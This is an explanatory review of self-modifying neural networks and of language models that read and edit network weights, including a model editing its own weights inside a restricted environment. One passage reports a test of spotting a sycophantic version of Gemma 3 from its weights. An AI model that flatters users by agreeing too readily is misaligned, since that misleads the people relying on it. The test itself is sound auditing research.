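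W_t = W_{t−1} × [I + σ(β) (φ(q) − φ(k)) ⊗ φ(k)]

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged. Every new column is therefore a mixture of the old columns. The network can rearrange and blend what the matrix contains but can't write in anything else, and a matrix of zeros would stay at zero forever. The 1993 network could add any amount to any weight.

### Learning new image classes

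Irie and colleagues first tested the SRWM on few-shot classification. In each test episode, the network sees one or five labelled images from each of five classes not used in its training, then has to classify another image. Random guessing gets 20% right. The images come from Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, or Mini-ImageNet, which contains colour photographs.

A convolutional network with fixed weights first turns each image into a list of numbers. A transformer-like network then reads the sequence of images and labels. SRWM layers replace its attention layers, which normally carry information from one step to the next, so the network has to store the examples in its weight changes. This is better evidence of useful self-modification than the small reimplementation of the 1993 design, whose hidden units could also have stored the examples.

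| Network | Omniglot, one example | Mini-ImageNet, one example | Mini-ImageNet, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRWM | 97.4% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| DeltaNet | 97.2% | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 96.3% | 46.6% | 59.0% |
| SNAIL, a transformer-like network | 99.1% | 45.1% | 55.2% |
| MAML, which adapts by gradient descent | 98.7% | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| HyperTransformer, which generates another network's weights | 96.2% | 53.8% | 67.1% |

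The SRWM clearly learns from the examples, but so does DeltaNet, with nearly the same accuracy. On Mini-ImageNet, the SRWM used 3.6 million trained weights, compared with DeltaNet's 5.5 million. Training was unreliable for both kinds of network. With many settings, accuracy stayed near 20% throughout training for some random starting points.

A second experiment changed the task partway through. The network classified a stream of images and received each correct label one step late. After about 74 Omniglot images, the stream switched to Mini-ImageNet. The SRWM and DeltaNet were almost equally accurate on Omniglot, at 92.3% and 92.2%, but on Mini-ImageNet the SRWM scored 53.3% and DeltaNet 50.4%. Irie and colleagues took this as a sign that the SRWM adapts rapidly.

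The paper's own results for the reverse order suggest another explanation. When Mini-ImageNet came first, the SRWM led by 53.5% to 50.7%, so almost the same gap appeared before the task had switched. The SRWM seems to be better at learning Mini-ImageNet classes in this setting, whether or not it has to switch tasks. On Omniglot, its lead grew when that task came second, but only from 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

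### Playing six games with one network

The next test used ProcGen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. Irie and colleagues trained each agent on six games together, with 200 levels per game and 300 million steps in total, then tested it on new levels. The agents differed only in the module between their vision layers and their output. The scores below are averages over three training runs, rescaled to make the games comparable.

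| Module | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| LSTM | 28.3 | 15.7 |
| SRWM with self-modification removed | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| SRWM with its changes erased at fixed intervals | 28.5 | 16.1 |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| SRWM | 34.6 | 20.0 |

Removing self-modification lowered the score on new levels from 20.0 to 15.3, although the two agents had almost the same number of trained weights (968,000 and 959,000). The games don't require memory of earlier events, and the LSTM, which has that memory, did no better on new levels than an agent without it. So the gain from self-modification probably doesn't come from remembering events in the game.

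Most of the gain came from two games. Self-modification raised the score on new levels from 4.7 to 9.0 in Bigfish, where the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, and from 49.6 to 54.6 in the shooting game Starpilot. It made little difference in the other four games. Agents trained on Bigfish alone did about equally well with and without self-modification, and the one without it scored 15.8, far more than either agent trained on all six games. Self-modification therefore seems to help a single network adjust to whichever game it is playing.

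DeltaNet got most of the same benefit, however. It scored 18.6 on new levels, which is close to the SRWM's 20.0 given standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.8, and it did slightly better on the training levels. It was also faster, running 2,300 steps a second compared with the SRWM's 1,700.

Irie and colleagues also tried replacing DeltaNet's slow weights with an SRWM, so that the network kept its fast memory but could change how it wrote to that memory. They tested this on four games in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The score rose from 51.8 to 59.0 on training levels, but only from 38.0 to 38.5 on new levels.

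### What the extra flexibility lets a network compute

In a DeltaNet layer, the current input alone determines the key, value and learning rate. In an SRWM, they also depend on the matrix, which earlier inputs have changed, so the same input can lead to different updates at different times.

This should help with a task such as parity, where the network must decide whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each new 1 has to change "even" to "odd" and "odd" to "even". Irie and others published tests of this kind in 2023. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues built a benchmark in the same way and ran several networks on it, with two sets of test strings for each task.

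| Network | Parity | Even number of a's | Repeats of "abab" | Equal runs of a's and b's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 46.4%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| DeltaNet | 98.2%, 10.1% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| SRWM | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| LSTM | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

Here the SRWM succeeds where DeltaNet fails. But the LSTM also has a perfect score, and its weights don't change while it runs. In both the SRWM and the LSTM, the current state affects how the network processes the next input, which a network can achieve with activations as well as with weights. The drawback of both is that training has to go through each sequence one step at a time, whereas DeltaNet can process many steps in parallel.

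Another possible use is continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. The experiment that switched from Omniglot to Mini-ImageNet didn't test this, because it didn't return to the first set of characters. Forgetting is a risk because the delta rule overwrites what the matrix has stored under a key. An outer loop can train against forgetting by retesting the network on earlier tasks, so that gradient descent favours starting weights whose updates preserve old knowledge. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2025 project by Irie and others in which self-referential networks learn their own algorithms for continual learning.

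### Hope: memories that produce their own targets

Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, applied self-modification to language models. They describe a model and its training as nested learning processes, some of which update at every token and others rarely. Their architecture, Hope, combines two new parts.

The first part is a self-modifying module that has several small two-layer networks, called memories, instead of a single matrix. One stores content, and the others produce the key, the value, the learning rate and a retention factor, which sets how much of the old memory to keep. All of them change as the model reads. At each update, a memory takes the current value as input and then learns to give the resulting output for the current key. Each memory thus produces its own target, much as the SRWM retrieves its own new value.

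The second part, the continuum memory system, is a chain of ordinary layers that update at different intervals. The layers that update less often are meant to preserve what the others forget.

Updating every memory after every token would be slow, so Hope divides the text into chunks. It computes all the keys, values and learning rates for a chunk from the memories as they were at the start of that chunk. This allows parallel training, but the way the model learns stays fixed within a chunk. Hope still got a perfect score on the formal-language tests.

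Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text. Hope averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, ahead of a transformer (53.4%) and DeltaNet (51.4%). It also beat Titans (56.8%), an earlier design whose memory changes while it runs but whose keys and values are produced by fixed weights.

Transformers were still much better at finding specific facts in a text. On a benchmark called FDA, the transformer scored 67.3 and Hope 41.9. In a test that hides several labelled items in 16,000 tokens of text, the transformer scored 61.4, Hope 14.8 and Titans 8.2.

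These comparisons don't isolate the effect of self-modification, because Hope also has a continuum memory system, which Titans lacks. The experiments on continual learning provide even less evidence about self-modification. In one, versions of Hope with ordinary attention in place of the self-modifying module learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from material in their context. Those with more levels of memory forgot less, so the improvement came from the continuum memory system.

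### Why self-modification can become unstable

A network that produces its own learning rate can make a large change to its weights, which may lead to an even larger change at the next step. Irie and colleagues were at first unsure whether the SRWM would stay stable if it kept its changes through an entire game. It did stay stable, and erasing the changes at fixed intervals removed nearly all the benefit.

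The function φ helps limit the SRWM's weights. If a key selects a single column, the update moves that column towards a weighted average of the existing columns, so no weight can leave the range of values already in its row. A key that blends several columns can push a weight outside that range, but φ still limits the size of the keys and queries. Hope does not limit its values in this way.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they adapted Hope's self-modifying module to images in *VisionHOPE*. VisionHOPE divides an image into patches and reads them in four directions, along the rows and columns. It has the same five kinds of memory as Hope, but each is a single matrix or row of weights. The memories return to their trained starting values for each new image.

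If M is any of the five memories, α the retention factor and η the learning rate, the update without safeguards is

M_t = M_{t−1} × [αI − η k ⊗ k − η (k − v) ⊗ k]

All five memories get multiplied by the same bracket. As with the SRWM, a memory can only rearrange and rescale what it already contains, but here the rescaling can get out of hand. Take the simplest case, in which everything is a single number, with α = 0.9, η = 0.5, k = 1 and v = −3. The bracket is then

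0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.6

so every memory becomes 1.6 times as large and changes sign. Ten such steps would multiply it by about 110. In reality the growth could be faster, because larger memories also produce larger values and learning rates.

Peng and colleagues limit the learning rate in two ways:

- **A soft cap** keeps the last term of the bracket smaller than 1 − α. It first calculates a limit L, which is 1 − α divided by the size of k − v, and then replaces η with L × (1 − e^(−η/L)). In the example L is 0.1 / 4 = 0.025. A learning rate of 0.001 hardly changes, while 0.5 falls to almost exactly 0.025.
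- **A clamp** keeps the first two terms together no larger than α, by cutting off any learning rate above 2α divided by the squared length of the key. That limit is 1.8 in the example, so the clamp does nothing.

With a learning rate of 0.025, the bracket becomes 0.9 − 0.025 − 0.1 = 0.775. Peng and colleagues prove that under both limits no memory can grow in overall size while the network reads an image, even when it works in chunks.

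As a side effect of the guarantee, the bracket always shrinks a memory at least slightly, so the memory cannot regain lost size until the next image resets it. This is tolerable for a small image of 196 patches but could be a handicap in a long text.

Without the soft cap, the numbers overflowed early in training and the model was unusable. Removing the clamp left accuracy unchanged at 82.3% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of photographs. The clamp changed only 0.0044% of the updates, so this model apparently did not need it, although the proof does.

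Peng and colleagues also replaced the soft cap with a hard cut-off at the same limit. The model then trained safely but reached only 81.8%. Its learning-rate memory produced learning rates above the limit in about half of all updates, and the cut-off reduced all of these to the limit. The soft cap preserves some difference between large and very large values, which is probably why it works better.

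### AutoHebb: controlling only when to learn

Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, give the network much less control over its weights. AutoHebb has a main network that answers questions and a small control network that decides how strongly to learn from each answer. Some weights in the main network are plastic, meaning that they change after every trial:

new plastic weights = λ × old plastic weights + η × m × (activity after ⊗ activity before)

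"Activity before" and "activity after" are the outputs of the layers on either side of the weights. The rule is Hebbian, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, and strengthens connections between units that are active together. The constants λ and η set the decay and learning rates. The control network produces m from the main network's activity and a signal for whether the answer was right. When m is zero, the network learns nothing from the trial.

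The update is an outer product, as in the SRWM, but AutoHebb can't set the key or the value. It controls one number per update, or two in a larger version. The control network's own weights stay fixed after training, so experience cannot directly change the rule that sets m.

Levine and colleagues tested AutoHebb on small ranking and grouping tasks. In the ranking task, eight items have a hidden order. The network sees 20 trials with neighbouring items, learning for instance that B ranks above C and C above D, and then has to judge pairs it has never seen together, such as B and E. In the grouping task, it has to work out which items belong together. Each task also has a harder version, in which one type of trial links what the network has already learned to something new. This trial joins two separate rankings in the first task and adds an item to an existing group in the second.

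The table compares AutoHebb with the better of two Hebbian networks that have no control signal.

| Task | AutoHebb, one signal | AutoHebb, two signals | Hebbian network without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 90.4% | 98.6% | 87.8% |
| Grouping | 94.5% | 93.3% | 84.4% |
| Joining two rankings | 91.8% | 97.6% | 83.8% |
| Adding an item to a group | 89.2% | 87.2% | 68.4% |

The control signal helps most with adding an item to a group. On basic ranking, the version with two signals is clearly better than the network without any, but the version with one signal isn't, because its score varied by several points between training runs.

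AutoHebb also learned to regulate itself in a way it had not been trained to. Repeatedly showing a conventional network the same pair can damage its knowledge of the other pairs. AutoHebb's control network gradually reduced m during such repetition, and AutoHebb retained its earlier knowledge.

Because the networks are small, Levine and colleagues could work out how some of them solved the tasks. The simplest ranking network stores one number for each item and compares two items by subtracting one's number from the other's. Joining two rankings required two sets of plastic weights. One set stores which items appeared together earlier, so that new information about one item can also affect the items it appeared with.

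Retaining two different skills was harder. After learning a ranking and then a grouping, the two-signal network scored 87.7% on the ranking and 77.2% on the grouping, where chance is 50%. The one-signal network scored 70.0% and 56.7%, and the Hebbian network without a signal scored 71.6% and 51.9%. The tasks are short and artificial, and Levine and colleagues designed several of them for this study, so it isn't clear that the advantage would carry over to larger problems.

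### How much does changing the learning rule add?

The most direct evidence comes from ablations, experiments that disable one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Behrouz et al. and Peng et al. each tested versions in which the content memory still changes but some of the parts that control how it changes stay fixed.

| System and test | Parts that stay fixed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
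| Hope, reasoning | none | 58.1% |
| | key | 56.9% |
| | value | 55.1% |
| | query | 57.4% |
| VisionHOPE, ImageNet | none | 82.3% |
| | key and value | 81.9% |
| | learning rate and retention | 82.0% |
| | all four | 81.7% |

The changing value memory matters most in Hope. Keeping only the key fixed lowers Hope's score by 1.2 points, as much as its whole lead over Titans. Perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, rises from 12.24 to 13.77 with a fixed key and to 13.90 with a fixed value. But removing weight decay, an ordinary mechanism for gradual forgetting, raises it almost as much, to 13.71. With a fixed query, perplexity is slightly better, at 12.19.

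None of Hope's ablations holds all the parts fixed at once or removes the self-produced targets. Behrouz and colleagues regard those targets as what separates a self-modifying memory from one that merely adapts, so the design's most distinctive feature remains untested.

In VisionHOPE's ablation, holding all four parts fixed lowers accuracy by 0.6 points, or about 300 of the 50,000 test images. The resulting version scores about the same as Vision-TTT (81.8%), a network of similar size that learns from each image by a largely fixed rule. Reading the image in four directions instead of one adds 0.7 points, slightly more than the ablation removes.

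Peng and colleagues also varied how often VisionHOPE can change the way it learns. It normally computes new keys, values and learning rates from memories that it refreshes every 14 patches. Refreshing them after every patch raised accuracy only from 82.3% to 82.4% and made the model nearly three times slower.

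## Can language models make sense of raw weights?

Hope, VisionHOPE and AutoHebb change their weights using formulas that researchers fixed in advance. A language model can instead study weights, work out what they do and decide what to change. In weight-space programming, it does this by reasoning and writing code, without gradient-based training. Experiments published in November 2026 show that the best models can recognise what a very small network does from its weights alone. With larger networks, the models depend on code and test runs, and simpler methods often do as well.

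### Networks trained to read weights

Researchers trained networks to read other networks' weights well before general-purpose language models could. Atkinson (2024) explains in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that weights and architecture fully determine a network's behaviour, so a second network might learn to turn them directly into an explanation. In practice, most of these readers predict something simpler, such as the first network's test accuracy or training settings. To train a reader to predict accuracy, researchers give it the weights of many networks whose accuracy they already know, and use those accuracies as the right answers.

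Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its function, so a model that reads the weights should give the same answer for every order. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) mentions architectures that respect this symmetry. A simple way to respect it is to process each hidden unit separately and add up the results. Suppose one unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and another has 1 and 4. A model that multiplies each pair and adds the products gets 6 + 4 = 10 in either order.

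*NeuroGen* (2025) applied the idea to language models and to writing weights as well as reading them. It first trains a language model on saved networks, then trains it to produce weights that suit a description of the data, task and architecture.

### Two kinds of experiment

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a range of tasks involving weights, without training it for any of them. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) sorted the tasks by the tools Astra had. In the table below, a run means sending one batch of texts or problems through the network.

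| Task | Weights | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game that a network plays | 17,000 | none | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape that a network draws | 24,000 | none | 3 of 3 right |
| Repair the controller of a simulated car | 172,000 | none | success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks for three small games | 20,000 | none | beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Analyse small language models | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 right |
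| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 runs | beat trained networks |
| Spot a sycophantic version of Gemma 3 | 270 million | Python | failed |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | 800 million | Python, 50 runs | 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve Gemma 3 at maths | 270 million | Python, 50 runs | failed |

Honnibal mainly complains that Takehi and colleagues present two techniques as one. Their summary moves from reading a network "just by looking at the raw weights" to improving Qwen, so a reader could easily assume that Astra did both in the same way. Astra read raw numbers only in the networks with at most 172,000 weights. It analysed every real language model by writing programs, as human engineers do. A single technique that worked on both the small games and Qwen would suggest a much deeper grasp of weights than a separate technique for each.

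### Reading weights as text

The smallest networks play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway (a game about crossing a road) on a 10 × 10 grid. Each square has five inputs, which indicate things like whether the player or a moving object is there. Each of the 500 inputs connects to 32 hidden units, so 16,000 of a network's 17,253 weights are each tied to a single square. Astra received the weights as text and named all four games.

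The prompt also told Astra what the inputs stood for. Goedecke (2026) shows in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that this reveals a lot about the games. Three lines of Python can measure the overall size of each input's 32 weights and plot the results on the grid. In Breakout, the player's inputs stand out in a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves. Goedecke thinks most people could name at least three of the four games from these plots.

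Training probably creates the pattern by leaving some weights unchanged. If the paddle never leaves the bottom row, the player inputs for squares in other rows are always zero. A weight whose input is always zero has no effect on the output, so its slope is zero and gradient descent doesn't change it.

Astra still had to find the pattern in a long list of numbers without plotting it. Eam and Skye (2026) tested a related skill in *What Did Astra See?* They turned a small picture of a playing card into a text file of colour values and left out the picture's width and height. Without running any code on the file, Astra guessed that it showed a playing card, probably the jack of spades. Reading a game network seems to take much the same ability to recover a two-dimensional picture from a list.

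In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) found that the skill isn't unique to Astra. He gave the same prompts to a much smaller model, which named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout after 46 to 65 minutes each. It had not finished with Freeway when he published the results. Another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, named Breakout in under ten minutes. The prompts still contained the labels, so the replication doesn't show how well the models would do without them. Ropinski and Kranz cite a study of small image networks in which language models' interpretations failed when the labels were shuffled.

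The shape-drawing networks have a similar weakness as a test. Maier points out in *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that their last layer connects hidden units directly to pixels, so its weights already look somewhat like pictures of the shape. Astra drew outlines, although the networks produce filled shapes.

The car repair described earlier is better evidence that Astra can make sense of trained weights, because the edit had to work. But it was one edit to one network, and Astra also had a recording of one failed attempt.

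When Astra wrote game networks from scratch, it had no trained weights to interpret. It devised a strategy, such as working out where the ball will land and moving the paddle there, and translated it into weights. The comparison networks learned by trial and error with PPO, a standard training method, for 500 million steps:

| Game | Astra's network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
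| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

Maier notes that the obvious comparison, with the same strategy written as ordinary code, is missing. Without it, we can't tell how much of the Breakout score comes from a good strategy and how much from Astra's skill in turning that strategy into weights.

### Analysing weights with code

Python let Astra work with networks too large to read as text. One experiment used three small language models that predict text one character at a time, with their input and output layers removed. Astra correctly identified which of three languages a model had learned in all six attempts, but its confidence was only 48% to 62%. It also used an existing method, published by human researchers, to identify exactly which attention heads (parts of a transformer that move information between positions) copied earlier text.

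Astra did worse at finding a behavioural flaw. Takehi and colleagues asked it to pick out a version of Gemma 3 270M that was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users. It failed all four attempts when given only the weights. When it could choose up to 16 texts and see which words the models attended to, it picked the right version in three out of three pairs. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so this is weak evidence.

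Test runs also made a large difference in Go. Without them, the network Astra wrote won 26% to 43% of its games against a trained network of the same size. With 50 test runs, Astra wrote a network that won 70% to 79%.

### How Astra stopped Qwen's loops

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small language model with a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode it often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt to Astra mentioned looping as a possible problem but didn't say how to fix it.

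Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from Astra's logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of productive reasoning and a version that went round in circles.
2. It ran the texts through Qwen and recorded the list of 1,024 numbers that represents each token at one layer.
3. It averaged these lists over the looping texts and over the productive ones. The difference between the averages, rescaled to length 1, is the loop direction, u.
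4. It changed weights in layers 15 and 19 so that they pushed Qwen's activations away from u instead of towards it.

The weights in step 4 form a matrix. Each column belongs to one hidden unit and holds what that unit adds to a token's representation when it is active. If w is a column, the edit is

new w = w − α × (u · w) × u

where u · w measures how far the column points along u. With only two numbers per column, let u = (1, 0) and w = (0.3, 0.5). Setting α = 1 gives (0, 0.5), which no longer adds anything along u. Setting α = 6 gives (−1.5, 0.5), which pushes the other way five times as hard.

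Astra chose α and the columns by trial and error on practice problems. Qwen got about 9% of these right before any edit, 33% with α = 1 in every column and 48% with α = 3. Replacing u with a random direction gave only 12.5%. The best edit used α = 6 on 64 columns in each layer and scored 55%. It changes 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
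| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93% | 33% |

The edit also improved Qwen's scores on following instructions, which fits the view that it removed a general obstacle rather than teaching the model mathematics. Takehi and colleagues agree that the edit lets the model finish answers it could already work out. In their experiment with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the maths score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, which also supports this view.

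Maier adds that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each limit on test runs. With a limit of 25 test runs instead of 50, Qwen reached just 14.1% on MATH-500, so luck may have played a large part.

### Simpler ways to stop the loops

The easiest remedy is to switch off Qwen's thinking mode, which is on by default. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, measured 41.0% on MATH-500 this way without any edit. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that an independent test found 44% to 52% with the same token limit as Takehi and colleagues. The increase from 7.9% to 48.1% is real, but most of it only restores what Qwen could already do with thinking mode off.

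Syed also supplied the gradient-based comparison that was missing from the original work. Qwen first solved practice problems with thinking off, and Syed used its correct answers as training examples. The training changed only the weights with the steepest slopes. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the results in thinking mode were:

| Weights trained | How Syed chose them | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 15.4% |
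| 140 | steepest slopes | 39.0% |
| 1,398 | steepest slopes | 42.9% |
| 1,398 | at random | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | at random | 43.4% |

Each training run took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor, and 50 examples were enough. The last row shows that although 131,072 weights are a tiny share of the model, adjusting about that many is enough for gradient descent to stop most of the loops, wherever those weights are.

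Syed's smaller edits work mainly by adding a constant. Qwen's layers have no biases, but a few of its activations hardly vary. One stays close to 2.24, so raising an outgoing weight by 0.1 adds about 0.22 at every token, much as a bias would. Astra's edit has a stronger effect when Qwen is looping.

With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5% and Astra's edit 6.7%, but with 32,768 tokens Astra's edit led by 52.1% to 45.7%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of the 139,750-weight edit raised the score to 62.2%, well above either alone and above Qwen's scores with thinking off. Syed tentatively suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning while the 139,750-weight edit makes the model stop when it is done. These results are the best sign so far that Astra's edit did more than a simple fix for loops would have.

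Other researchers found that Astra's search was easy to automate. Barry replaced the choice of columns and strengths with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve exactly or nearly so. He used it to find small changes that push looping tokens away from u while hardly affecting productive ones. Astra had spent about eight hours on this choice, while each linear program took about a minute to solve. The new edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test. When Barry also replaced Astra's loop direction with one computed from Qwen's own transcripts, the score was still 47.8%.

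Wang and colleagues show that the edit is mathematically a special case of activation steering, an established technique that changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its activations. Goedecke likewise thinks a competent researcher would have taken the same steps. Both are right about the method, but Astra also had to diagnose the problem, choose the method and carry it out. Wang and colleagues particularly credit its decision to use short texts it made up, which gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real transcripts.

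### Repeating the search

*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 such searches with Astra. The searches covered seven benchmarks and two models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with up to 50 test requests per search. In six searches, Astra rated none of its edits reliable enough and kept the original weights.

Three searches had the same aim, to make the small model better at maths. All of them changed the same matrix in the last layer, but with different results:

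| Search | Values changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023 | 29.45 points |
| Second | 1,037,572 | 5.00 points |
| Third | 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

In the first search, Astra built a direction by contrasting Qwen's representations of "Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" with those of words that suggest progress, such as "Therefore" and "Next". It then subtracted this direction from one column of the matrix. The second search shows that finding an edit like this depends partly on luck. The size of an edit is also a poor predictor of how well it works.

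The maths edit also raised the small model's score on SciBench, a set of science problems, by 20.10 points, more than the 17.11 points gained from Astra's edit for SciBench itself. This is easier to explain if the same loops were lowering scores on both tests than if each edit taught its own subject.

Qwen3.5-9B had much less room to improve, scoring 97.70% on MATH-500 before any edit. Astra's most promising candidate edit raised the score on practice problems by almost 30 points but lowered the MATH-500 score to 97.35%. The three edits that Astra kept for this model gained between 1.5 and 3 points. One of those gains, on scientific coding, came from solving two of 65 problems instead of one.

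### Changing other behaviour

*IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues, 2026) tested ten kinds of edit on Gemma 3 4B, such as making "saffron" mean a cube or making the model answer in French by default. The editors could read parts of the weights, change them with a few simple operations, and test the edited model a limited number of times, but they couldn't use Python.

The benchmark rewards changing the target behaviour without damaging anything else:

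reward = (new success rate − old success rate) / (1 − old success rate) × share of other abilities kept

An edit that raises success from 20% to 60% and keeps 95% of the other abilities scores 0.4 / 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.475. An edit that makes things worse scores zero.

GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.46 at its best setting and Astra 0.44. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.21, and three open-weight models scored below 0.06. More reasoning didn't reliably raise scores. Because the skill appeared so recently, von Csefalvay and colleagues suspect that developers have begun to teach it.

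Results varied widely by task. The best editors taught Gemma nearly all the new word meanings, so weight edits can add simple associations as well as remove obstacles. But no editor got the model to return structured data by default, and only one improved its control over answer length, and only slightly. Each editor attempted each task once, so small differences between scores mean little.

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) compared edits with ordinary training on the same data. Each of four editors received 16 examples of a simple task, such as naming a country's capital or giving the opposite of a word, and had to edit Qwen2.5-0.5B so that the model could do the task with no examples in its prompt. Counting unfinished runs, the editors averaged between 80.5% and 92.6%, and four kinds of gradient-based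 training averaged between 86.5% and 88.2%.

The editors had an advantage because they already knew the tasks and wrote extra examples. When Skianis and Likas limited the models to the 16 examples, Gemini 4 Argon scored 85.8%, slightly below the trained models, and Astra scored 81.0%, clearly below them.

But the edits were often easier to understand than the results of training. A typical edit repurposes a few nearly inactive hidden units. Their incoming weights detect the format of the prompt, and their outgoing weights then add a direction that represents the task. Claude Fable 5.1's edits typically changed about 8,500 numbers, and a person can read what each part does. In 37 of 47 sparse edits, the readable part alone was enough to preserve the accuracy.

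The switch also explains the main weakness of these edits. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy with Fable's edits fell to 13%, compared with 48% for a small gradient-based edit and 89% for the original model with examples in its prompt. Editors told in advance that they would face four wordings raised average accuracy across all four from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell somewhat.

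In a preliminary study of image classifiers, Ropinski and Kranz also found that Claude Opus 5.5 mostly edited weights whose meaning is easy to work out. It made over 90% of its changes in the last layer, where each row of weights belongs to a particular class. They then trained classifiers to respond well to such edits. This raised Astra's score, after subtracting side effects, from 0.46 to 0.79 on one of the hardest tasks, correcting a confusion between two classes. How well a language model can edit a network therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

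### Writing in a new skill

*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) showed that weight edits can give a model an ability it lacked, although the failure on Gemma 3 270M had suggested that they might only uncover existing abilities. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 edited two small language models so that they could multiply numbers of up to 20 digits. Before the edits, one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had almost never multiplied long numbers correctly, even when it reasoned step by step.

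The agent almost always left the original weights unchanged. It added new attention heads and hidden units to the existing layers, with gates that keep them at exactly zero unless a particular form of prompt appears. It could run the model only on numbers of up to six digits, but the finished models correctly solved every test problem with numbers of up to 20 digits. LoRA, a standard method of light training, got at most 2.1% right at the lengths the original models couldn't handle.

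An earlier experiment with addition shows how such a module works. The new weights find the matching digits of the two numbers, work out whether there is a carry, and output the last digit of the sum. For 7 + 8 with a carry of 1, the total is 16 and the output is 6. The modules check only a limited number of columns for a carry, so they could get an unusual problem such as 444,444,445 + 555,555,555 wrong, because the carry from the last column has to pass through eight columns in a row.

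As with the Breakout network, the agent translated procedures it already knew, here addition and multiplication, into weights. It did not have to discover these methods in the weights, but it did have to work out how the existing model represents digits and their positions, because the new parts take their input from that model. For multiplication, its manual described designs that had worked in earlier sessions. For two other tasks, following walking directions and evaluating logical expressions, the agent designed the modules itself. It produced a working module in 17 of 20 sessions and ran out of time in the other three.

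Modules for six reasoning tasks raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark from 19.95 to 41.05, above the 35.01 of a related model with 7 billion weights. The entire gain came from those six tasks, and scores on the other 18 didn't change. The new skills also depend on the form of the prompt, so the addition module doesn't help with sums inside a word problem. Even a perfect calculator for addition and subtraction would have raised the model's score on a set of such problems only from 23.5% to 28.25%.

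## Can a language model improve itself by rewriting its own weights?

Astra stopped a much smaller model from looping. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues tested whether a model can make such a repair to itself. They gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B a copy of its own weights and asked it to get better at competition mathematics. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, mostly because more of its answers finished within the token limit.

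### How a session works

A session begins with a report on how the model did on 256 practice problems. The report gives the share of right answers, the share that hit the token limit, and how many of those ended in repetition. The model then works in turns. In each turn it writes a few sentences of reasoning and takes one action:

- run Python code, which can read the weights and write new values into the copy (up to 200 times)
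- have the original weights, the edited weights or both answer practice problems
- read the hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next, for texts of its choice

The last two actions share a limit of 20 requests. Fan and colleagues call each request a forward pass, although one request can cover hundreds of answers. The software blocks gradients, optimisers and the internet, so every new value comes from code the model wrote. It also rejects edits that change the input or output layers or that only multiply a whole matrix by one number.

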